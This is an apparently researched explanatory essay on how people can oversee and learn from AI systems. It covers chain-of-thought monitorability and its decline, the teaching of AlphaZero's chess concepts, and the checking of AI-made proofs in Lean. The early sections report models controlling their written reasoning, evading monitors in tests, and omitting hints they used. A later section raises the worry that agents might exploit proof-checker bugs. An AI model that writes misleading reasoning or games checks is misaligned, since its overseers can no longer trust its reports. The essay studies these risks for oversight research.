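Three days after Astra's release, Pachocki gave three reasons in *An Alien Mind* why OpenAI can rely less on written reasoning than it used to, none of which was recurrent depth.

Models now mix reasoning with other activities. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, the chain of thought was a separate block of text that no one graded. Current agents reason while they send messages to people, work with other agents and use tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, so it has become harder to keep that supervision from also influencing the private reasoning.

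Models have also become better at controlling what they write while they think. In OpenAI's tests, which *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes, Astra controlled 60.9% of chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. This control has helped recent models evade monitors in some tests. It also means that models may increasingly compose their written reasoning, as they do the text they write for users.

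The reason most relevant to readability is that models can do more without writing anything. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this by having models solve mathematics problems without writing out any steps. The hardest problems that Astra could solve would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, 凤凰网 reports, while no model they had tested before got beyond about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates, and AISI had warned in September that an earlier estimate for Astra might be too high because the model could have seen some of the problems in training. The team's paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

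Better training on text seems to be one of the causes. Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity:

perplexity = 2^(average surprisal)

A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity after the first stage of training can later do more without written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) supports this, and also finds that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The OpenAI researchers expect models' chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

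People disagree about how much of Astra's decline this explains. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed it to a jump in intelligence rather than to the architecture or direct pressure on the chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the drop was too large to fit the earlier trend, so something else must have changed as well. OpenAI later found that some changes in architecture improve reasoning without words, which makes it harder to rule out that recurrent depth contributed. The essay points out that it would be better news if Korbak's explanation were wrong, because a company can undo a bad design decision but developers are unlikely to give up better predictions of text.

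### Readable working that did not produce the answer

A chain of thought can be complete, clear and sensible without showing how the model reached its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. They then looked at the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

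Both models are now old, and the test makes omissions likely because a model can use a hint without writing anything down. Written reasoning is better evidence when the model could not have solved the problem without it. If a problem takes more sequential steps than the network can fit into one pass, the model has to write down some of the intermediate results. Researchers can check whether the model uses a written result by changing it, letting the model continue, and seeing whether the final answer changes to match.

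The rise from 6 minutes to 40 therefore matters even to someone who isn't worried about deception. With earlier models, readers could be fairly confident that at least part of the working was necessary on problems that would take a student more than 6 minutes. With Astra, they can have the same kind of confidence only on much harder problems. Below that level, the working might be how the model found the answer or an explanation of an answer it already had.

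How much this matters depends on what the reader wants. Someone learning mathematics can benefit from a clear, correct derivation even if the model found the answer some other way. But someone who needs to know whether a model will handle the next case correctly has to know what it relied on in this one. For example, a hiring manager who reads a well-argued assessment of a candidate would want to know whether a remark in the covering email had influenced the model.

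Trying to make the text more readable can make this problem worse, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to write it for show. OpenAI therefore tries not to grade its models' chains of thought. According to Pachocki, OpenAI hid them from users from the start, mainly because showing them would have created pressure to make them presentable. Hiding the reasoning may keep it more faithful to how the model reaches its answers, but most people who work with these models then can't read it, even when it is in plain English.

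The policy is also easy to break by accident. OpenAI discovered that it had graded some chains of thought during reinforcement learning and investigated whether this had made the models harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* judged that the company's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the mistake would otherwise have raised. Anthropic has made a similar mistake.

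### What developers can do about it

Korbak and colleagues argue that the readability of models' reasoning depends partly on how developers choose to build and train them. They propose that developers measure how much a reader can learn from each model's chain of thought, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. A developer might reject a more efficient architecture, or return to an earlier version of a model, if the reasoning became too hard to follow. The paper also discusses reasoning in numbers and cites research on a technique similar to the one reported in Astra. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that people on both sides of the September argument, including Pachocki, had helped write the paper.

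*Monitorability Is Trainable* offers a way to go further and repair reasoning that has become uninformative. Its researchers add a stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the model's own output:

information = uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning − uncertainty after reading it

Suppose a model is equally likely to give any of four answers, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. A chain of thought that narrows these to one gives the reader 2 bits of information, while one that leaves all four equally likely gives none. This measure doesn't require anyone to judge whether the reasoning looks good, so the model is under less pressure to produce reasoning that only looks good.

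The researchers tested this on models whose chains of thought they had deliberately made worse in three ways, including by compressing them. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports improvement in every case. The extra training also helped undamaged models, making their unsafe responses easier to predict and their written reasoning more relevant to the final answer. This is the best evidence that developers can do something about the problem. However, a private code could be just as informative as English, so developers would still need to check that people can read the result. The method also can't force a model to write down steps that it no longer needs to write.

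To keep R1's reasoning readable, DeepSeek rewarded it for staying in one language, which slightly lowered its performance. Most developers could accept that loss, but they might lose much more by giving up recurrent depth. If the savings that Kahn cites also apply to the largest models, a developer that refused to use the technique would need two to ten times as much computing power to match one that used it. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that developers are unlikely to keep to a small amount of recurrence, because any company that used more would have an advantage over the rest.

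There are also pressures to keep reasoning readable. Micah Carroll, who works on safety at OpenAI, expects that developers will soon struggle to use more capable models responsibly unless they can monitor them, so all developers would benefit from agreeing on limits. That is true of the industry as a whole, but a single company might still do better by breaking the agreement, at least until something went wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard with precise technical specifications. Dean Ball, whom *Astra is hard to monitor* also quotes, wants independent experts to inspect companies' architectures, because the public argument in September had almost no reliable information about what OpenAI had built to draw on.

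In Astra's system card, OpenAI also makes a partial commitment not to accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour will carry over to new situations. It does not specify the limit, so no one outside the company could tell whether a future model had crossed it.

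## Whether people can learn concepts that machines found first

Game-playing programs don't write down any reasoning, so people who want to learn from them have to work out their ideas from their moves. In 2016, AlphaGo surprised professionals with the 37th move of its second game against Lee Sedol, which it went on to win. The move placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board, and players learn early that pressing an opponent from there usually gives away too much territory along the side. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a person playing the move at 1 in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. *Learning to Play* (2026) quotes commentary by Fan Hui, a former European champion, who wrote "This goes beyond my understanding" and thought a person would never dare to play the move because its value was too hard to estimate.

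Players have since made some sense of the move. It gives up territory at the side for influence over the centre, and Fan Hui came to regard AlphaGo's control of the centre as "second to none". *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes an account that some players first thought AlphaGo's operator had made a mistake, but that the move is now "part of Go knowledge". However, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, write that people do not yet understand the general concept behind it. Both can be true, because a player can explain why the stone worked on that board without knowing what pattern AlphaGo had picked up or where else it applies. Someone who has learned the concept should be able to use it in a new position.

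### Looking for new concepts in AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test with chess. McGrath and colleagues had already found many human concepts in AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in it that people lacked, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

The researchers first checked whether AlphaZero's games were likely to contain concepts that human games lack. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and counted how many independent directions the activations varied in. In one late layer, the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones. The boards were no more varied in AlphaZero's games, so the difference arose inside the network. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something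 the human games don't, though the additional directions may not correspond to useful ideas.

To find particular concepts, the researchers used the way AlphaZero chooses a move. It explores a tree of possible continuations and settles on one line of play. At every position along a line, the activations in a layer form a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for a matching list of weights that would turn these numbers into a score:

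concept score = (weight 1 × activation 1) + (weight 2 × activation 2) + …

The weights had to score the chosen line at least as high as the rejected lines at every step. Many sets of weights can do this, so the researchers took the set with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to make most of the weights zero. Suppose the activations are (3, 1, 2) in the chosen line and (1, 2, 2) in the rejected one. The weights (1, 0, 0) give scores of 3 and 1, so one of the three numbers is enough to separate the lines. The researchers reversed the comparison for plans that work by avoiding something.

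This produces many candidates, including familiar concepts and patterns that apply to only one position. The researchers therefore started from positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, which favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training. They then tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. They used a version that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Training on these positions improved its grasp of the concept faster than training on a random selection of AlphaZero's positions.

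This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then tried to rebuild each remaining concept from the directions found in human games and from those found in AlphaZero's games, and kept only the concepts that AlphaZero's directions reproduced better. That removed 27.1% of those that remained. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

### Four grandmasters and 13 concepts

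The pupils were four grandmasters who had all won some kind of world championship title. Each studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first tried to solve the puzzles on their own, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

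| Grandmaster | Correct before the lessons | Correct after the lessons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In total, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lessons and 24 of 51 afterwards. They called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "very nice", but also "not natural". One found the positions "very complicated", and one said an idea was hard to spot even after seeing the solution.

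In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a sensible developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which tempted Black to attack it by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The bishop ended up on the same square, but the pawn's advance had weakened the protection around Black's king. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together, and still have the better position. Without the pawn on h6, White would be losing. Strong players know every idea in this plan. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from human players mainly in when it uses such ideas and how it combines them, partly because it gives less weight to the value of the pieces.

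The gain is encouraging, but the study is too small to show much about how well such teaching works. The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, showed no change on 3 and got worse on 2. If improvement and decline were equally likely, at least 8 improvements out of 10 changes would happen about one time in 18. The study also had no comparison group, and the researchers acknowledge that the lessons may have taught players to look for strange moves in general, although they think players this good already do so. A better experiment would give some players lessons on one concept and test them on another.

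Even if the players really improved, they may not have grasped AlphaZero's reason for a move. A player could find the right move for a different reason, or by learning to recognise positions where a quiet move works. The researchers struggled to describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle. They suggest that it involves using the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term goals, which could describe much of strong chess, and they admit that it may not be clear what its examples have in common. The grandmaster who studied the concept went from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4.

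The filters also make it impossible to estimate what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The researchers discarded concepts that their AI student couldn't learn, and chose the human pupils most likely to learn the rest. They present the result as a proof of concept, and it shows that some concepts found inside a network without using human labels can probably be taught by example.

### What Go players learned after AlphaGo

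The evidence from Go covers far more people. *Computers and chess masters* describes research by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of Go players' decisions stayed fairly stable until a free AI program became available in 2017. Decision quality then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players improved more. For comparison, Shin and colleagues looked at Korean Army players, who had no access to the program. These players did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

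The timing suggests that watching AlphaGo's games taught players less than having a program of their own. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) notes the same difference. At first, players could see only the moves AlphaGo played, but open-source programs later let them see what an AI would play in many other positions. A player could then try a move the program had rejected and see how it responded.

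Players could still make better moves by memorising them without knowing why they work. Professionals now study the opening sequences of AlphaGo Zero, a later program that learned without human games. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) found that players' decisions became better and more original after such programs appeared. But it does not establish how much of this came from learning how the programs choose moves and how much from memorising the moves themselves.

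The change was also smaller than the excitement over move 37 might suggest. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) examined 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI caused only a modest, short-lived disturbance in how they opened the game. Beheim takes this as a sign that people and programs had been converging. The analysis concentrates on the first two moves, so it could miss changes in how people play the middle of the game.

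### A strategy that outlasted its teachers

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested whether people could use a machine's strategy on new problems and pass it on. Their 1,155 participants made ten moves through a network of points, gaining or losing money-like rewards on each move. A player who always took the best immediate reward could earn at most 10 × 200 = 2,000 points. The best strategy began with three losses, which opened the way to much larger rewards:

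(3 × −50) + (7 × 400) = 2,650 points

A simple AI found this strategy in less than five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks. In the groups without machines, only one of 600 people discovered it. The researchers placed three machine players in only the first generation of 15 other groups and let each later generation learn by watching players from the one before. In 9 of these groups, people were still using the strategy in the fifth and last generation.

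Every network was new to the player, so memorising a route would not have helped. About 30% to 50% of the people in the later generations also wrote that they were deliberately accepting losses, although nobody had explained this to them. That is more direct evidence of understanding than a higher Go score, because these people could state the idea as well as use it.

But the strategy was simple enough for anyone to understand in a sentence. The machine was useful because people dislike losses and had little time to explore. In pilot experiments, participants could not learn and pass on strategies that needed long, precise sequences of moves. Brinkmann and colleagues also point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has not yet given scientists new intuitions the way AlphaGo and AlphaZero have given them to players.

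### Ideas that no one was likely to have

People may also miss an idea because nobody in their field has the right mixture of interests to think of it. Artiles and colleagues looked for such ideas in research on language models. They broke 16,068 papers into 273 recurring building blocks, such as a training method or a way of testing a model, and considered all 3,353,896 combinations of three blocks.

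One model scored each combination for coherence. It had learned which blocks tend to appear together in papers, so it gave a high score when each block was fairly predictable from the others. A second model scored how available the combination was to existing researchers. It compared the combination with the past work of 39,791 authors and took the median similarity among the closest matches, so that one person with unusually broad interests couldn't make an idea count as available. The researchers put both scores on a common scale and ranked the combinations by:

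(1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability

Setting β to 0 selects the combinations most like existing papers, and setting it to 1 selects those researchers are least likely to think of, whether or not they make sense. Artiles and colleagues used 0.7 and had Claude turn the chosen combinations into short proposals.

The proposals were more varied than Claude's. By a measure that discounts overlapping ideas, 300 of them amounted to about 225 distinct ideas, compared with 56 when the researchers asked Claude for combinations one at a time, and 198 when Claude produced all 300 together and could see what it had already suggested. Claude kept returning to interpretability.

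The evidence that the proposals were good is weaker. Ten raters gave the proposals and Claude's own ideas the same average score, 4.03, but ideas built from three randomly chosen blocks averaged 3.75. Claude wrote up the ideas from every method, so it may have made poor combinations sound reasonable. The comparison also included only ten ideas from each method. Two of the researchers co-founded a company that sells tools for finding research ideas.

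A test against later papers avoids some of these problems. Using only work from before 2025, the researchers ranked every combination and checked whether the top 10,000 included those that appeared in papers in 2025. With β at 0.4, the list contained 40 of that year's combinations whose blocks had never before appeared together in a paper, about three times as many as expected by chance. The combination in one 2025 paper on speeding up language models ranked 1,489th on coherence alone but first when unavailability had about equal weight. With β at 0.9, the list contained none of the year's combinations, which could mean that the ideas were too far ahead of the field or that they were bad.

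All of these ideas combine concepts researchers already have, so teaching them takes little more than writing them down. Artiles and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot produce a new building block.

### New words for what machines know

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim think people will need new words for concepts that only machines have. Chess players can discuss a game quickly because they share terms such as "fork" and "pin". A new word also discourages researchers from assuming that a model's concept is the same as a familiar human one. If they find a pattern that roughly tracks whether a review is positive, calling it "sentiment" makes it easy to overlook cases where it tracks something else.

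One objection is that a long enough description in ordinary language would work as well as a short word. Hewitt and colleagues accept that such a description may exist, but reply that a short word is easier to combine with others, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse". They also accept that people can name a concept without understanding it.

A language model converts each word into a list of numbers before processing it. The researchers add an invented word and train only its numbers, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers, until the word leads the model to give the preferred kind. The rest of the model stays the same, so its answers don't change unless someone uses the word.

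Two of the three experiments taught human concepts to a small Google model called Gemma. One word helped it write answers of a requested length. Another made its answers more varied, which helped in a game of guessing a number from 1 to 9. Gemma normally kept guessing 5 or 7, and had only about a 20% chance of finding the right number after 100 tries. The third experiment tried to bring a concept from the model to people, by training a word to stand for answers that Gemma itself rated as good. When asked for extremely "good" answers in this sense, Gemma wrote answers that it scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for extremely "not good" ones. People learned something fairly modest from reading them, namely that the good answers were effusive and some of the bad ones were refusals.

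Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught a model new words for seven kinds of answer, including short, flattering and deliberately wrong ones. On average, the words moved the model 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to the intended behaviour. The researchers then asked the model, which had never seen definitions of the words, to describe what each one meant. When they replaced the words with these descriptions, the descriptions moved the model 83% of the way.

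The technique could help people learn a concept that they can't name, but a description that works on a model may mean little to a person. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a word trained to produce one-sentence answers, its suggestions included "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and also shortened the answers of Gemini, a larger Google model. English speakers wouldn't expect "lack" to mean "brief". The researchers already knew what the trained word was for because they had chosen all seven concepts themselves. If only the model had the concept, they would need to test whether people could use the concept after reading the description, much as Schut and colleagues tested grandmasters on new puzzles.

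### How much teaching can do

Together, the four grandmasters attempted 103 puzzles to study 13 concepts, and solved 11 more after the lessons than before. Schut and colleagues kept the lessons short because world champions have little time. They think players would learn more with longer lessons and a chance to try their own moves against AlphaZero. The second suggestion fits the evidence that Go players improved once they had programs to experiment with. Few other fields have a way to check answers as convenient as comparing them with AlphaZero's preferred move. Testing a new concept in medicine, for example, might take years of patient outcomes.

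A few experts can learn a concept from the machine and then teach it to others, so the effort put into the first lessons benefits many people. In the experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues, people preserved a strategy by watching one another, although 6 of the 15 groups eventually lost it. Experts would also have to keep up with new concepts. An AI student can easily sort through thousands of candidates, but a person still has to study each one that remains.

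Teaching can therefore close part of the gap, mainly where an idea combines familiar elements and people can practise it with quick feedback. Experts have little time to study, so it matters which concepts they choose. Schut and colleagues chose concepts that were new and easy to teach, which makes sense for improving at chess. But someone responsible for a medical or engineering system would need to understand the concepts behind its most important decisions, and those may be among the hardest to learn.

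## Whether people can check results they cannot follow

An engineer who has no time to learn a machine's concept may still be able to check the machine's answer. If an AI system reports that 8,633 is 89 × 97, anyone can confirm it with one multiplication. Someone looking for the factors unaided might divide by each prime in turn, and would reach 89 only on the 24th try. With a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes, a computer can still do the multiplication almost instantly, but no publicly known method would let an ordinary computer find the factors in a reasonable time. The multiplication doesn't show how the system found the factors, but the person checking doesn't need to know that.

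Some claims lack evidence that a person can easily check. For example, a program might evaluate a chess position as lost for Black whatever Black plays, and a full demonstration could involve more lines of play than anyone could read. Someone checking such a claim can sometimes do better by asking questions than by trying to read the whole demonstration.

### Questioning a stronger prover

Computer scientists have studied how to check results one cannot follow since the 1980s, in work on interactive proofs. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a checker with very little that a claim is true. The checker chooses questions at random, so the prover can't prepare for them. A good method lets an honest prover succeed and almost always catches a dishonest one.

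For example, suppose you are colour-blind and a friend says that two balls, which look identical to you, are different colours. You hide the balls behind your back, swap them or not on the toss of a coin, and ask your friend whether you swapped them. If the balls were identical, your friend could only guess, and would get 20 answers in a row right about one time in a million. So after 20 right answers in a row, you can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though you can't see the difference.

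Building on work by Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, Adi Shamir showed in *IP = PSPACE* (1992) how far questioning can go. A checker with limited time can test any claim that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, even if settling it directly would take longer than the age of the universe. The method turns the claim into one about a very long sum, which the checker can test without adding it up. A small case uses the formula

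f(x, y) = x + 2y + 3xy

Suppose the prover claims that the formula's values add up to 9 when x and y each take the values 0 and 1. The checker asks for the total over y alone, leaving x open, and the prover answers 5x + 2. This gives 2 when x is 0 and 7 when x is 1, which do add up to 9. The checker then picks a random value for x, such as 10. The prover's answer gives 52, and the original formula agrees:

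f(10, 0) + f(10, 1) = 10 + 42 = 52

A prover who falsely claimed the total was 10 would have to send a different expression, such as 6x + 2. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the checker picks x from a million values, at most one would fail to expose the false claim. With 100 variables, the sum would have about 10³⁰ terms, but the checker would need only about 100 rounds of questions.

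This guarantee is much stronger than any that Chater's kind of questioning can offer, because it holds however clever or dishonest the prover is. But it covers only claims that someone can state exactly, and at the end the checker has to work out one value of the formula without the prover's help. Few questions in medicine or politics can be stated that exactly, but those in mathematics can. In 2026, mathematics became the main test of whether people can rely on machine reasoning they have not followed.

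### Three proofs from the autumn of 2026

A mathematical prover can avoid questions by writing out every step in enough detail for a computer to check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes this as checking a proof exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People used to translate proofs into this form by hand, and the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. AI systems can now do the translation. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of Lean code that its agents had written in 11 days.

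The most famous result of the year was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the prime numbers. Near a number x, about one number in ln(x) is prime, which is one in 14 near a million. The hypothesis sets a tight limit on how far the count of primes can differ from this pattern. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean.

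Checking the proof took about a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, who develop Lean and its main library of mathematics, expressed full confidence in the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checking programs had accepted it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, in which all 175,187 files compiled and a second, independently written program found no errors.

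Understanding the proof is taking much longer, partly because Alpöge released no paper explaining it. Two days after the release, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with help from Claude and two rival AI systems. The guide derived the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, but that inequality depended on 13 further hypotheses, none of which the guide proved outright. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects human mathematicians to need years. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) predicts that they will be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

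The proof's length is a poor measure of how unfamiliar its ideas are. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original's length. They also made a more readable edition about four times as long. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) breaks the argument into "one hard estimate and two well-understood transformations of it". The estimate relies on tools that number theorists already use, such as Galois representations. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search towards a setting where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. The proof therefore seems new mainly in how it combines known tools.

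People understood the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture much sooner. The conjecture can be described with a dial that reads between 0 and 1 and is controlled by a row of switches. Each group of at most d switches adds its own fixed amount to the reading when all of them are on. The conjecture is that if the reading varies appreciably, flipping some single switch must change it appreciably on average, however many switches there are. An ordinary computer can then predict a quantum computer's answers on most random inputs by reading the most influential bits one at a time, so the quantum computer can't have an exponential advantage on yes-or-no questions of this kind.

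*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (PSI, 2026) reports that an AI system from the startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof on the third day of a run, and that the proof checker Lean accepted it. Four specialists who had proved a special case in August then read the proof and found that it "draws on and extends several lines of work" in their field. Their exposition, linked in Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), was available two days after the public announcement and a few weeks after the company had privately told Aaronson about the proof. He had not yet understood the proof himself, but he believed it because Lean had accepted it and the specialists had followed it.

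*OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, identifies a newly constructed auxiliary equation as the key to OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how long waves can stay sharply focused. OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October, had a Lean version the next day and published both on 26 October. Its announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, calls such manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise groups to understand the results. OpenAI therefore treated the proof as finished before anyone had got very far in explaining it.

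In all three cases, a computer could check the proof long before most mathematicians could follow it. The time people took to understand each proof seems to depend heavily on who was ready to read it and how well it was written. OpenAI's earlier release, on 6 October, included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards for many years. Aaronson (2026) quotes her reaction in *The Mathocalypse*: "It feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics." She complained that much of the proof was unclear and that it named earlier results without discussing them enough. An expert could raise the same objections to a badly written paper by a human.

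### Human proofs that hardly anyone had read

Long before AI, mathematicians relied on proofs they hadn't followed. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its proof fills tens of thousands of pages by many people, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that no human had fully understood it. In autumn 2026, the startup Axiom Math used AI to produce a formal version in Lean. In the process, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

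The classification was right all along, but its readers could not have confirmed that themselves. They trusted that specialists had read the parts and that any serious mistake would have come to light. Even the author of a proof may want more assurance than that. The mathematician Peter Scholze wasn't entirely sure of a result he thought might be his most important, so he asked for a computer check (Quanta Magazine, 2021).

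A machine's proof in Lean can be more trustworthy than a human proof in a journal to an outsider who understands neither, because the Lean proof has no gaps that an expert might have skipped over.

### What formal verification leaves to people

A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to decide whether the statement means what people intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example using Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy

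aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

when n is at least 3. A careless translation into Lean asks for natural numbers instead of positive ones. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the translated statement is false. The code defining it still compiles without complaint.

To check the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, people have to read only about 20 lines, because Lean's library, Mathlib, already contains the underlying definitions. Even so, the statement needed care. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) presents Mathlib's version, which concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Zeta has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns a value there. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts that Loeffler's first version overlooked this. The oversight did no harm because the assigned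 value is about −0.977, but if it had been 0, the formal statement would have been trivially false. Such a misstatement would soon come to light, because nobody could prove it. A statement that is accidentally too easy to prove is more dangerous.

Other theorems require far more reading. The statement of Axiom's classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them written by AI. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of its most unusual groups. He thinks the strongest evidence that they are right is that Axiom's proof works. In OpenAI's October release, 290 results came with Lean code, and the code for about 38 of them did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

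People also have to trust the checking program. In 2026 AI systems became good at finding bugs in such programs, and some researchers worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an agent do this unasked. Breitner nevertheless wrote a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, assuming ordinary set theory is sound. The Lean community used it on the Riemann proof. Lean-checked proofs also have a good record so far. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted three proofs withdrawn and 14 repaired within days of OpenAI's October release. The withdrawn papers had no Lean code, and in November Aaronson knew of no AI result with a Lean proof that had needed a retraction.

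Even a correct proof of the right statement may not help anyone see why the result is true, which matters for practical reasons as well as for science. OpenAI's models also disproved the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption in hundreds of papers about how slowly computers must solve certain logic problems. The proof has passed Lean's checks, so researchers now know that some faster methods are possible. But finding useful ones will take much more work, and people who understood the proof would have a better idea of where to look.

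Rushing to put all of mathematics into formal languages could make this harder. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalize it, but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. The definitions matter most, because every later theorem builds on them and people must be able to read them.

### Training a model to be checkable

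Most work has no equivalent of Lean, so researchers have tried training models to write solutions that a weaker reader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a large model both as a "helpful" prover, rewarded for correct solutions that convinced a much smaller verifier model, and as a "sneaky" prover, rewarded for wrong solutions that convinced it. They then retrained the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and repeated the process several times.

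The sneaky prover is meant to stop the helpful one from learning to be merely persuasive. If a smooth style were enough to convince the verifier, the sneaky prover would adopt it too, and the next verifier would learn to ignore it. Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People who were short of time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although nobody had trained the model on their judgments. But they became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes.

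The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy from training as a model trained purely to get the right answer, a loss the researchers called a legibility tax. By comparison, DeepSeek accepted only a slight loss to keep R1's reasoning in one language. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the legibility tax by training one model only to find correct answers and another to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easy to check. This works for someone who only wants to check the answer, but the rewritten solution may not show how the first model found it.

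Long arguments are also hard to check, because a dishonest system can hide a mistake in one of hundreds of plausible steps, and even an honest system of equal ability may be unable to find it. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) designed a debate between two AI systems in which an honest one can win without doing much more work than its opponent. Their guarantee requires the argument to be stable, which roughly means that tiny changes in how probable each step is don't change the conclusion. Many real arguments may not meet that condition.

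### Questions with no quick test

This training also requires problems with known answers, because the researchers could not otherwise have rewarded the helpful prover for correct solutions. Without known answers, they would be rewarding whatever convinced the verifier, and the model could become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

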